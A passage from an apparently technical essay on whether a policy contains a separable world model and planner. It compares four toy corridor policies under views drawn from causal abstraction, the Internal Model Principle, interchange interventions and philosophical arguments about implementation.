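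Average performance is weaker evidence. Nayebi shows that if one bet wins with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, a policy that chooses the wrong one 15% of the time falls only 5% short of the best possible chance of winning. Good average performance on bets with such similar odds is therefore little evidence of what the memory distinguishes. Nayebi also shows that when tests fall into separate blocks, the information a policy holds has a kind of modularity. These divisions follow the tasks, so they might separate what the policy knows about moves left from what it knows about moves right, rather than modelling from planning.

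### Would the cheapest policy keep them apart?

The main objection to this view is Flint's construction, which the entangled policy follows. If every policy with separate modelling and planning has an equally successful blended counterpart, no theorem about performance alone can imply separate parts. A theorem could still show, as Flint hoped, that the most computationally efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

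We have some reason to expect a separable model when a policy has many goals. The planner policy stores its two probabilities once, and for each simple goal it only has to calculate and compare two chances of success. The entangled policy has to repeat its loop for every new goal. If the loop takes 1,000 rounds with ten candidates each, a hundred goals require a million candidate evaluations. A policy that kept the results of its modelling would avoid most of this work because it could reuse one model for different goals. This reuse is also why Wentworth's repair requires the task to arrive late and vary.

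A longer example in the comments under Wentworth's post supports the same conclusion. A central computer builds simple robots, and each day it copies the ones that performed best the day before. It is hard to locate a world model or a planner in this system. To improve the robots faster, the computer could learn from video of them to predict how any given robot policy would perform, then search for policies with good predicted results. The predictor would clearly be a world model and the search would clearly be a planner, both added to improve performance. But the commenter suspects that this is just one of many ways to organize information for action, and doubts that all natural processes use it.

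Efficiency can also favour blending. If every goal in the corridor depended only on which direction is more reliable, the most efficient policy would store that one fact and discard the probabilities. If a moderate number of goals were common, it might store ready-made answers for those in a table and keep a model for unusual requests. The table would contain information about the corridor outside the model, so even this sensible design would leak by Wentworth's standard. Nobody has proved that the most efficient policy separates modelling from planning, and I expect any such theorem to need a wide variety of goals and a specified penalty for using memory and computation.

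### Looking for parts in trained networks

Probing experiments on trained networks give mixed evidence about separability. The Othello network responds to edits of its internal board, but it often computes the legal moves before the full board is readable, so some information about those moves must reach the output without passing through the finished board. In the language models that Balcells and colleagues edited, by contrast, the rest of the activations could not make up for a wrong belief.

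These networks predict symbols and don't receive goals, so they can't show whether a model is separate from a planner. Testing that in a policy would require choosing a candidate part, listing the messages that cross its boundary and estimating the leakage. There are many candidates, because even a network of 100 units can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Looking for groups of strongly connected units would shorten the list, but strong connections don't show what a group does. The search could also miss a model that is represented like the Othello board, which corresponds to directions in the activations. Each direction can involve many units that also serve other purposes.

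### The verdict on the four policies

The planner policy contains both parts. The query "how likely is this move to succeed?" can be answered from its two stored numbers, and its procedure takes in a goal and returns a course of action. Across many corridors, the numbers affect its actions only through the answers to these queries. We have to count the initial writing of the numbers into memory as an observation, because otherwise the interface wouldn't explain why they match the corridor. The corridor is too small to test whether the interface is narrow, since two queries reveal the whole model.

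The table policy has no part that answers queries about moves, so it doesn't contain a world model, but it is less clear whether it contains a planner. The table as a whole takes in a goal and returns actions, and for goals on its list, those actions are as good as the planner's. If the interface is all that matters, a long enough table counts as a search process. Under Wentworth's definition, we judge the policy by its structure but each part by its behaviour, so the difficulty of the first view also applies to the parts.

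Even in the entangled policy, the record of past moves and the rule for scoring candidates could together count as a separate world model. They take in observations and answer queries about how well a given pair of probabilities fits the evidence, and the rest of the loop uses the record only through these scores. Wentworth leaves the form of the queries open, so this could be enough, but it would not be if the model had to answer queries about what a move will lead to. Flint suspects he could entangle the steps further, which might remove even this boundary.

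The idle-model policy fails this view's test because nothing queries its two stored numbers. This is the first of the four views to distinguish it from the planner policy, because it requires the search process to use the model. The Markov blanket condition alone would be misleading here. If someone calculated the table from the stored numbers, the table and the numbers share about 11.3 bits of information with no interface between them, so the formula gives a large leak even though neither now affects the other.

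## Fifth view: the internals mirror an idealized agent under intervention

On the fifth view, a policy contains a world model and a planner if its internals mirror those of an idealized agent that has both, and still mirror them after someone edits the internals. The fourth view requires the policy to use its world model and the model to be a separate part, but the fifth drops the second requirement because the match can extend across the whole policy.

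### A map that preserves the dynamics

It helps to begin without any edits. Suppose the policy updates its internal state m to G(m, o) when it receives an observation o, and the idealized agent updates its state n to G*(n, o). A translation map h from the policy's states to the agent's preserves the dynamics if

h(G(m, o)) = G*(h(m), o)

for every state and observation. On the left, the policy takes a step and h translates the result. On the right, h translates first and then the idealized agent takes the step. For example, suppose the agent numbers the corridor's positions from 1 to 5 and the policy uses some code of its own. If h translates the current code as 3 and the policy then observes that it has moved left, h must translate the new code as 2.

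In control theory, the Internal Model Principle reaches a conclusion of this kind about a controller's internals. B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham stated it in 1976. According to the summary in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), its central claim is that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of outside disturbances contains a model of the system that causes them.

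*The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* (2025) sets out Wonham's abstract version. Let x be the joint state of the controller and its environment, φ(x) the next joint state and c(x) the controller's part of x. Some joint states are good, and the system stays forever within a set X⁺ of good states. The theorem also needs two less obvious conditions:

- Feedback: while the joint state is good, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
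- Detectability: someone who watched only the controller could eventually work out which state in X⁺ the system started from.

The conclusion is that no two joint states in X⁺ share a controller state, and that the controller has an update rule ψ of its own with

ψ(c(x)) = c(φ(x)).

The controller's state therefore determines the environment's state, both now and at every later step. If two different joint states in X⁺ shared a controller state, the feedback condition would make the controller go through the same sequence of states from both. Watching the controller would then not be enough to tell them apart, which contradicts detectability.

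Suppose a gate must be closed at high tide and open otherwise, and the tide goes through four phases: rising, high, falling and low. A timer with four steps, started at the right moment, satisfies both conditions, and its current step shows the phase of the tide. A controller with only the states "open" and "closed" violates the feedback condition, because "open" must lead to "closed" when the tide is rising but to "open" when it is falling. A gate with this controller needs to sense the water, perhaps with a float. The theorem therefore applies to the gate run by the timer but not to the gate that senses the water.

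The feedback condition comes from a standard picture of regulation, in which the controller receives only an error signal and so receives nothing when there is no error. A commenter under the post asked whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. The author said this was about right, and added that Wonham also claims the assumptions hold for real controllers that regulate successfully.

### Two clocks and a rock

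*Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), by the same author, explains why the theorem doesn't settle the agent structure problem. It gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Each clock's state determines the other's, so each counts as a model of the other, but smashing one clock doesn't affect the other.

*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Imran Thobani, 2024) gives another example. A radioactive rock lies by the sea, where high and low waves alternate every hour. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. Later waves never move it. The rock's radioactivity shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed, and its location shows which kind of wave came first. Together they determine the current wave, so the rock counts as a controller that models the sea. Thobani concludes that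 this notion of a model is far too permissive. He thinks a model must also make predictions that represent the other system in a usable form.

The theorem also doesn't cover how a controller gets from bad states to good ones, and it assumes there is no randomness. In the corridor, a policy that tracked its position without using observations would have the wrong position after the first failed move.

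The clocks and the rock show a weakness in any definition that covers only what happens without intervention. If a decoder always reads the idealized agent's state correctly, it satisfies the equation for h on every state the policy reaches. The idle-model policy passes this test because a map can read its two stored numbers as the agent's estimates, calculate the agent's predictions from them, and copy the action. The map is right at every step because the table gives the same action the agent would choose.

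### Corresponding edits with corresponding effects

Causal abstraction deals with this by adding interventions. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. A policy's program is a causal model whose variables are memory cells or activations, and the idealized agent is a much smaller one. The agent is a causal abstraction of the policy if

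τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ(u), ω(i))

for every situation u and every permitted intervention i. Here L(u, i) gives the values of all the policy's variables after the intervention, and H does the same for the agent. The map τ translates values and situations, and ω translates interventions.

This is the earlier equation with edits added, but much depends on how one chooses the maps. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, criticize an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues. Under that definition, any two causal models are abstractions of each other if there is only one possible situation and no permitted intervention. Choosing ω freely causes trouble even when interventions are allowed. Suppose variable B copies variable A in one model, but the two are independent in another. If "set A" in the first model may translate as "set A and B to the same value" in the second, the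 models seem to match, even though the person making the edit has supplied the connection that the second model lacks.

Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An edit to the detailed model counts as an edit to an abstract variable only if it fixes that variable and leaves the others free. In one of their examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the abstract model records only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting its total in the abstract model, but setting a single vote has no counterpart there because the total can still vary.

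In their strictest version, constructive abstraction, the detailed variables fall into separate groups, one for each abstract variable, and there may be one leftover group. The equation must hold for every edit that τ can translate. An edit to the leftover group corresponds to doing nothing at the abstract level, so the leftover variables must have no effect on the rest. The idle-model policy therefore can't be matched to a planner by leaving out its table, since the table determines its actions.

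### An idealized agent for the corridor

We can draw an idealized agent with five kinds of variable: observations, estimates, a goal, predictions and an action. The observations determine the agent's estimates of the two success probabilities. The estimates and the goal determine the predicted success of each route, and the predictions determine the action.

In the planner policy, the two stored numbers match the estimates, and the results of its calculation match the predictions. For the goal of reaching an end and returning, it predicts 0.8 for the left and 0.6 for the right, so it goes left. If we lower the stored 0.8 to 0.5, it predicts 0.5 for the left and goes right, as the idealized agent would. For the goal that requires three straight returns from the left end, it originally predicts 0.512 for the left and 0.6 for the right, so it goes right. If we raise the stored 0.8 to 0.9, the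 prediction for the left rises to 0.729 and the policy goes left. We can also leave the estimates alone and set a prediction directly.

The same edits don't change what the idle-model policy does. It goes left for the first goal and right for the second, whatever its stored numbers are.

### Swapping states between runs

Setting part of a neural network to an arbitrary value may put the network into a state that it would never reach on its own. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use interchange interventions, which copy a value from another run. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location and then adds z. The test is to run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations at that location with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis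 is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the outputs match the hypothesis for every pair of inputs, and the same holds for the location that stores z, the two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

They applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are related, for example whether one contradicts the other. The sentences contained several quantifiers, such as "every" and "no". The candidate algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results. A BERT-based network was right on about 88% of new examples, and a simpler network, an LSTM, on 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm's causal structure, while the LSTM showed no sign of it.

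In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use interchange intervention accuracy to quantify how closely an algorithm approximates a network. This accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The score needs a baseline because a policy can score above zero without using its model. Suppose each corridor's two success probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We replace the idle-model policy's left estimate with one from another corridor and give it the goal of reaching an end and returning. The swap doesn't affect the policy's route. The idealized agent changes its route only if the right-hand probability lies between the old and new left-hand ones, which happens a third of the time, so the idle-model policy scores 67%. It scores zero if we count only the swaps that change the idealized agent's route.

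### Worst case or average

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) allows for error by measuring the distance between the two sides of the equation. In the basic definition, the error is the largest distance over all permitted interventions and situations. Other versions apply when the probabilities of the situations are known. One averages the distance over situations but still takes the worst case over interventions. Another measures only how often the distance exceeds a threshold, so small errors don't count.

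The average error can be more informative than the worst-case error. Suppose the planner policy stores each probability in 8 bits and has a bug that makes it go left whenever its left estimate is exactly zero. The distance is 1 when the policy's route differs from the idealized agent's and 0 otherwise. The faulty planner then has a worst-case error of 1, the same as the idle-model policy, although it plans correctly for 255 of the 256 possible values of the left estimate. If we pick the edited values at random, its average error is about 0.004, compared with 0.33 for the idle-model policy.

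But the average error depends on which edits one tries. If every edit sets the original corridor's left estimate between 0.7 and 0.9, the best route for the simple goal never changes, so the idle-model policy has an average error of zero. A worst-case definition avoids this problem unless it permits only edits like these.

Beckers and colleagues give a reason for some averaging. When we set a room to 70°F, we don't usually consider heating one corner enormously and freezing the rest, even though the average temperature could be right. They propose a distribution over the detailed ways of carrying out each abstract intervention. The error is averaged over those ways, and the worst case is then taken over the abstract interventions. This seems sensible for a neural network that spreads an estimate across many units, because most combinations of activations that translate to a given estimate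 would never occur. The faulty planner still fails under this measure, because "set the left estimate to zero" is itself an abstract intervention.

### Finding the match

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations correspond to the agent's variables. The 2021 study tried many candidate locations and tested each with swaps. This method works only if each variable has its own separate group of units. A network could store the sum of the two probabilities in one unit and their difference in another. The units would hold 1.4 and 0.2 in the original corridor, and 1.4 and −0.4 in a corridor with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. Swapping the first unit between these corridors changes nothing, and swapping the second changes both estimates.

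Distributed alignment search learns which directions in the space of activations to swap. It starts with some rotation of the activations and assigns a few of the rotated coordinates to each of the agent's variables. It copies those coordinates from another run, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. If the output differs from the agent's, the search adjusts the rotation and tries again, keeping the network's parameters fixed. In the example, it could find the direction that corresponds to the total of the two units, which is twice the left probability. Replacing the original total of 1.6 with the other corridor's 1.0, while keeping the gap between the units the same, gives 1.1 and −0.1. These encode estimates of 0.5 and 0.6, so the policy should go right.

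Researchers have to check the learned directions on pairs of runs that the search didn't use. They also have to limit the kind of map the search can learn, because an unrestricted map can make almost any network seem to match almost any algorithm.

### Editing a table or a loop

It is less obvious how to lower the left estimate in the table policy. If its list includes the bets on fifty attempts, 40 of the 50 entries for moves left are "right", giving an estimate of 0.8. Changing 15 of these to "left" lowers the estimate to 0.5. But the entry for reaching an end and returning is still "left", whereas the idealized agent would now go right. Each entry affects only its own goal, so editing one group of entries cannot change what the policy does for other goals.

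Rewriting every entry to suit the new probability would make the table's answers right, but whoever rewrote them would have to do the planning.

The entangled policy has a record of past moves. Suppose someone changes the entry for leftward moves from "8 successes in 10" to "5 successes in 10". If the loop then runs for the goal of reaching an end and returning, candidates that favour going right gain weight, q falls towards 0 and the policy goes right. Once the loop has finished, the policy acts on q alone, so an edit made then has no effect until the loop runs again.

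Its predictions are harder to locate. In a run of 1,000 rounds with ten candidates each, the idealized agent's single prediction for the left route corresponds to a weighted average of 10,000 temporary numbers. Changing one of them has almost no effect, but changing all of them as the loop uses them has the right effect, just as setting all 33 votes sets a group's total. Constructive abstraction permits such a group, even though it is spread over time and no memory cell ever holds the average. The loop can therefore still match the idealized agent on this view even though, as Flint observes, its memory never contains an overall world model.

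### Which idealized agent?

Whether the table policy fails depends on which variables we give the idealized agent. Suppose the agent has only a goal, one variable that holds both estimates, and an action. We can then match the whole table to that variable. Swapping in another corridor's table makes the policy act as the agent would with that corridor's estimates, so the table policy passes every swap. It fails only if the agent has separate estimates that we can edit one at a time, or predictions that we can edit directly. If the agent has only an input and an output, the match is purely behavioural, as in the first view.

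Specifying the idealized agent in more detail creates another problem, because there are usually several ways to compute the same thing. A network that adds three numbers could start with x + y or with y + z, and it could match one algorithm without matching the other. Likewise, a planner could predict each route's success separately or calculate only the difference. It would be odd to say that a policy doesn't plan just because its method differs from the one in the diagram. A definition should probably require a match with at least one member of a family of idealized agents, but nobody has agreed on which agents the family should include.

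It is also unclear whether the agent must be optimal. Suppose a policy estimates and predicts correctly but always adds 0.1 to its prediction for the left. In random corridors, it disagrees with an optimal agent about 9.5% of the time on the simple goal, but it perfectly matches an agent with the same bias. The second comparison seems to describe the policy better, since the bias is a fault in its choices, not a lack of planning. But if people can define the agent after studying the policy, they could copy every quirk until the "idealized agent" is just the policy's own program. Even a table perfectly matches an agent that looks up its actions in a table. The family of allowed agents must therefore be fixed in advance and include only agents that clearly have a world model and a planner.

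### Does the test assume its answer?

*General agents contain world models* warns that this kind of evidence may be circular. A policy passes the test if it adapts its actions correctly when someone intervenes on its world model, which amounts to behaving competently under interventions. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that any such policy must have a causal world model. Assuming that a policy behaves consistently under intervention is therefore close to assuming that it has a causal world model.

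Experiments, though, can test for this agreement instead of assuming it. Researchers edit the internals and see what happens, and a network can fail, as the LSTM did. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) even uses agreement under interchange interventions as a training target, which makes sense only if a network can lack it. The interventions also differ from those of Richens and Everitt, who alter the environment and tell the policy what changed. Interventions in the fifth view alter the policy's internals and leave the environment alone. A table policy with entries for altered corridors could adapt perfectly to each one and still fail when someone edited its left estimate.

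The closeness that the paper points out would be a fault in a theorem that assumed consistency under edits, but not in a definition, which should be nearly equivalent to the thing it defines. The agent structure problem needs a theorem that derives this consistency from success, perhaps with a limit on the policy's size. The Internal Model Principle doesn't provide one, because its conditions already contain most of its conclusion.

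### The verdict on the four policies

Suppose we swap only the left estimate between random corridors and compare each policy's action with that of the agent drawn above. For the table policy, we swap its entries for the fifty bets on moves left. For the entangled policy, we assume long records and swap the part about moves left before the loop runs. The approximate scores, as percentages, follow.

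| Policy | Reach an end and return | Bets on moves left | Bets on moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Entangled | nearly 100 | nearly 100 | 100 |
| Table | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Idle-model | 67 | 67 | 100 |

The last column is uninformative because the left estimate is irrelevant to those bets. The table policy's perfect score on moves left is hardly more informative, since the swap replaces the entries that the policy then looks up. Of the three goals, only reaching an end and returning tests whether an edited estimate affects a decision elsewhere, and on that goal the table policy does no better than the idle-model policy.

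Neither of those two policies has anything that corresponds to the idealized agent's predictions, so neither mirrors its planning. The planner policy mirrors both the agent's estimates and its predictions. The entangled policy does too, but only if the map may combine thousands of temporary values, so whether it counts as mirroring the agent depends on how much computation we allow the map to do.

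## How much may the translation contribute?

Every view except the third relies on a translation map. The first uses a recovery procedure, the second uses a decoder, and the fifth maps the policy's states to those of an idealized agent. The fourth interprets the outputs of some part of the policy as answers to queries about the environment. A powerful enough map can supply the structure it is meant to detect, and almost every policy would then count as containing a world model and a planner. Philosophers of mind ran into this problem before machine-learning researchers did.

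### A rock that runs any program

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. Chalmers sets out the argument and answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

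A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 can be mapped to an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Outside radiation keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s₁ be the physical states that occur in the first minute, s₂ those in the second, and so on up to s₇. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The method works for any automaton without inputs, because whoever writes the map can look up the automaton's next state and assign it to whatever the rock does next.

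A rock can't imitate an automaton that responds to inputs. But Putnam argued that anything with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. He concluded that functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of internal organization, implies behaviourism, the view that only behaviour matters. By the same reasoning, the fifth view would amount to the first, since any policy that acts like a planner would also mirror one.

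### What Chalmers's reply secures

Chalmers objects that Putnam's map covers only what the rock happened to do. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, it might have entered states the map doesn't label. In a real implementation, any state that maps to A would lead to one that maps to B, however the system got there. An implementation must also mirror the transitions that a particular run never uses.

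Chalmers shows, by repairing Putnam's argument, that these requirements are easier to meet than they look. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably steps through new states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. This system implements every automaton without inputs, because each dial setting gives a new sequence of physical states for the map to label. For automata with inputs, the system needs a dial and a record of all its inputs. With these two additions, a program that always answers 0 implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and answers 0 either way.

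The table policy is in the same position. It has to keep track of the goal and the history to find the right entry. A map can assign each combination of goal and history to the state the planner policy would be in at that point. With a dial to stand for any other planner states, all the transitions match for every goal and history in the table. But writing this map requires running the planner.

Chalmers solves this by requiring separate components. The automaton's state becomes a list of values, each value must correspond to its own physical region, and the transitions must be right for every combination of values. The table policy fails this test if the planner's left estimate is one of the components, because no region of the table holds that estimate for all goals.

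This makes false implementations of complex automata impossible in practice, though still logically possible. In a false implementation, every component has to record the previous values of all the components. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers thinks even such a system shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or causally relevant states, but leaves open how to define either condition.

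He also concedes that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place and we still want to say that it stores the value. But if components can overlap without limit, the test becomes the same as the one for automata whose states have no parts, and a system can again pass it just by recording its inputs.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states the automaton goes through as it runs a program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, and Chalmers accepts that Putnam's construction reproduces a trace. Reproducing a trace matters little for the agent structure problem, which concerns what a policy would do across many environments. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one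 system to implement several complex automata at once. If so, the same policy could contain more than one planner under a single definition, each corresponding to a different account of what the policy is doing.

### Any network, any algorithm

Distributed alignment search relaxes Chalmers's requirement, because it looks for separate coordinates only after transforming the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the transformation can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

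- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activations in that layer leads to that output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
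- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation patterns can occur, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can ensure that no two patterns share a value on any coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole pattern and therefore the input, which determines all the algorithm's variables. An observer could thus work out any variable from any coordinate.

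A swap combines coordinates from different runs, usually into a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can translate this combination back into any unused pattern of activations, including one that makes the network output what the algorithm would output after the swap. Small changes in the activations don't alter the network's top choice, so there are uncountably many such patterns, enough to give every combination its own. The network only needs different activations for different inputs and the ability to produce each output, because the map itself can compute what the algorithm would output.

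This resembles Chalmers's false implementations, in which every component also records everything. His records would soon outgrow the known universe, but these fit because a real number has unlimited digits. The theorem is an idealization, since a 32-bit coordinate on an actual computer can distinguish only about 4.3 billion patterns. In the corridor, however, a much simpler map can achieve the same effect.

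### How to make an idle model work

The idle-model policy stores two numbers that it never reads and takes its actions from a table. Suppose the map keeps the two numbers but replaces each table entry with "agrees" if a planner given those numbers would choose that action, and "disagrees" otherwise. This map is invertible because there are only two actions. If someone calculated the table correctly, every entry becomes "agrees".

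If we copy a left estimate of 0.5 from another corridor and keep the marks, every mark is still "agrees". When we translate back, the inverse map therefore has to fill the table with the actions a planner would choose for 0.5 and 0.6. The entry for reaching an end and returning changes from "left" to "right", and the policy goes right. In the fifth view's test, the idle-model policy matched the idealized agent after only 67% of such swaps. With this map it matches after all of them, although it makes no more use of its two numbers than before.

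### Experiments on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues proved that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. They therefore trained maps of increasing power, from linear ones to invertible neural networks with several layers. One task was to decide, given four vectors, whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The researchers tested how well a small network matched an algorithm that works out the two equalities separately. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the information is harder to manipulate there. With non-linear maps, all the layers matched almost perfectly. The most powerful map reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random parameters, where guessing would give about 50%.

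A second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm records the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the answer. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear map matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect when the models' parameters were random.

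The untrained models violate the theorem's last assumption, since they can't do the task. They score well because the test measures outputs after a swap, when the map has rewritten the activations. A simple check that replaces a run's activations with its own would catch them. An invertible map then changes nothing, so the model gives its usual wrong answer. The check wouldn't catch the idle-model policy, because its usual answers are right.

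The maps also had limits. One algorithm for the vector task copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step, and the non-linear map matched it only about half the time. The map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm almost perfectly but not 1,280,000, probably because it was too small. So although unrestricted maps make the definition empty, the maps researchers can train are already restricted in ways the researchers may not have chosen.

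### Linear maps

Researchers usually restrict the translation to linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was close to perfect only at the end of training. This makes the linear map look like the better detector of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

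Allowing only linear maps excludes some genuine planners. Suppose a move left succeeds with probability 0.8 and a move right with probability 0.6. A policy stores 0.6 and the probability that a move left and a move right would both succeed, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. When the goal is to reach an end and return, it goes left if 0.48 exceeds the square of 0.6. In general, this test picks left exactly when left is more reliable. The policy can plan for other goals with similar formulas and never needs to calculate 0.8.

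In a corridor with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the same policy stores 0.9 and 0.45. If we copy the 0.45 into the original corridor, the implied left estimate is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, not 0.5, and the policy still goes left when the idealized agent would go right. No linear map avoids this problem, because the meaning of the second number depends on the first. Real networks may store information in similar ways. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store the sequence in a non-linear form.

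Linear maps can also contribute too much, as the second view's linear decoder did when it supplied the corridor's dynamics. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task.

Whether a map is linear depends on the coordinates. If we describe the same policy by the logarithms of 0.6 and 0.48, division becomes subtraction, and a linear map can isolate the left estimate. Requiring the coordinates in which the network does its arithmetic may not settle the choice, because a network uses several kinds of operation, and each may suit different coordinates.

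### Short maps

Another option is to allow any map but charge for its length. Write K(W) for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the model W, and K(W | π) for the length of the shortest program that prints it when given the policy π. The difference is the amount of information about the model that the policy supplies. Suppose the model takes 10,000 bits to describe and a translator of 1,000 bits can produce it from the policy. Then K(W | π) is at most 1,000 plus a constant c, so

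K(W) − K(W | π) ≥ 10,000 − 1,000 − c = 9,000 − c.

The policy must therefore supply about 9,000 bits, however the translator works. This holds only if 10,000 bits is the length of the model's shortest description. A short translator could print a file of 10,000 zeros, for example, without using the policy.

The accounting doesn't work for a single corridor, because two probabilities at 8 bits each take only 16 bits, and any realistic translator is longer than that. But suppose one 1,000-bit translator must work for 1,000 corridors with random probabilities. Together the models take about 16,000 bits, so the policies must supply about 15,000 bits, or 15 per corridor.

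Penalizing a translator for its length can be unfair to a policy with an untidy memory. Suppose the policy's model consists of 1,000 numbers of 10 bits each, scattered at random among a million memory cells. Each address takes about 20 bits, so a translator that lists the addresses needs about 20,000 bits, twice the length of the model. The policy would then not count as containing the model, even though it uses the model all the time. A shorter translator might find the addresses in the policy's own program, but only if the definition lets it read the program as well as the memory.

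The length penalty is also too lenient, because a short program can do a lot of computation. The first view's recovery procedure is short, so the table policy counts as containing whatever its choices reveal. An encrypted model also counts if the translator includes the key, even if the policy has no way to decrypt it. The map that used the idle model needs little more than a planning procedure, which in the corridor is a few lines of code. We could penalize running time as well, but we would then have to decide how many steps are equivalent to one bit.

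The constant c is conventional because it depends on the programming language. Changing the language can add as many bits as an interpreter contains, which might exceed 9,000. The model's precision is also a choice, and it affects the model's length but not the information the policy contains.

### Maps that work on unseen inputs

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it relies on perfect information about the network and all its activations. This suggests fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low.

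However, the maps for the untrained models had also passed a test on sentences held out from training, but those sentences used familiar names. "Unseen" can mean a new sentence, a new name, a new language or a new environment, so researchers have to choose which of these the map must handle. The random-label controls for decoders depend on a similar choice, since they detect only the kind of memorization that the labels allow.

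A demanding test can reject a planner just because its code is irregular. Suppose a policy rounds probabilities to 256 levels and gives each level an arbitrary code number. It uses tables to multiply and compare the codes directly, so it never converts them back. A map fitted to corridors that use 200 of the levels can't predict the codes for the other 56, because the codes have no pattern. The policy still contains the model and plans equally well with all 256 levels.

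The map for the idle-model policy, however, easily passes the generalization test, which rules out maps that memorize answers. This map calculates its answers with a rule for marking the table entries. The rule works for every pair of probabilities and every goal in the table, and it doesn't have to be fitted to any examples.

### One map for every policy and environment

The strictest way to prevent tailoring is to fix the map before seeing any policy or environment. The recovery procedure in *General agents contain world models* is fixed in this way. If it returns a probability of 0.8 for one corridor and 0.3 for another, the difference must come from the policies.

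Doing the same with internals is hard because renumbering a network's units changes nothing about how it works, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. A map that always reads the estimate from the seventh unit would accept some of these networks and reject others that differ only in the order of their units. A universal map has to ignore such differences. The recovery procedure does so by considering only behaviour, but it therefore misses the myopic agent that consults an accurate simulator before every move, and it gives the table policy the same credit as the planner.

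Even the recovery procedure relies on some translation that it doesn't perform. Its bets refer to the environment's positions and moves, and the theorem assumes that the policy can process them in that form. If a policy used its own code for goals, someone would first have to translate the bets into that code, and the translation would differ from policy to policy.

A compromise is to fix one map for a family, such as all networks with the same architecture and training method, and test it on members that were not used to choose it. Penalizing the map's length then becomes more informative, because the penalty is spread over many environments. The choice of family is still a convention. If the family is narrow, the map can depend on quirks of its members, but requiring one map to work for a wide family excludes policies that merely have an unusual layout.

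This compromise would still admit the idle-model policy, because the same marking rule works for every policy of that kind. Of the four restrictions, only linearity reliably excludes the rule, but it also excludes the planner that stores 0.48 instead of 0.8. To classify both policies correctly, a definition would have to limit both how much the map computes and how much information about the environment it contains. The map would have to be allowed to divide 0.48 by 0.6 but not to select the policy's actions.

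## Can a planner be contained in the way a model can?

Anyone can check the 0.8 in the planner policy's memory against the corridor by counting how often a move left succeeds. The policy's planning procedure has no counterpart in the corridor. One way to produce the table policy is to run this procedure in advance and store the results.

Methods for finding a model mostly ignore planning. On the first and third views, for example, a policy gets no credit for it.

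When a policy chooses badly, its behaviour may not show whether its model or its planner is at fault. Suppose a policy stores 0.4 for a move left instead of 0.8, but plans perfectly with the numbers it has. For the goal of reaching an end and returning, it goes right, with a failure rate of 0.25. A policy that stores the correct numbers but always picks the route with the lower prediction also goes right. Two faults can also cancel out. If a policy stores the two probabilities the wrong way round and picks the lower prediction, it goes left, which is optimal. Its faults are exposed only by another goal, such as one where the left-hand task requires three straight returns. The policy still goes left, although going right is better.

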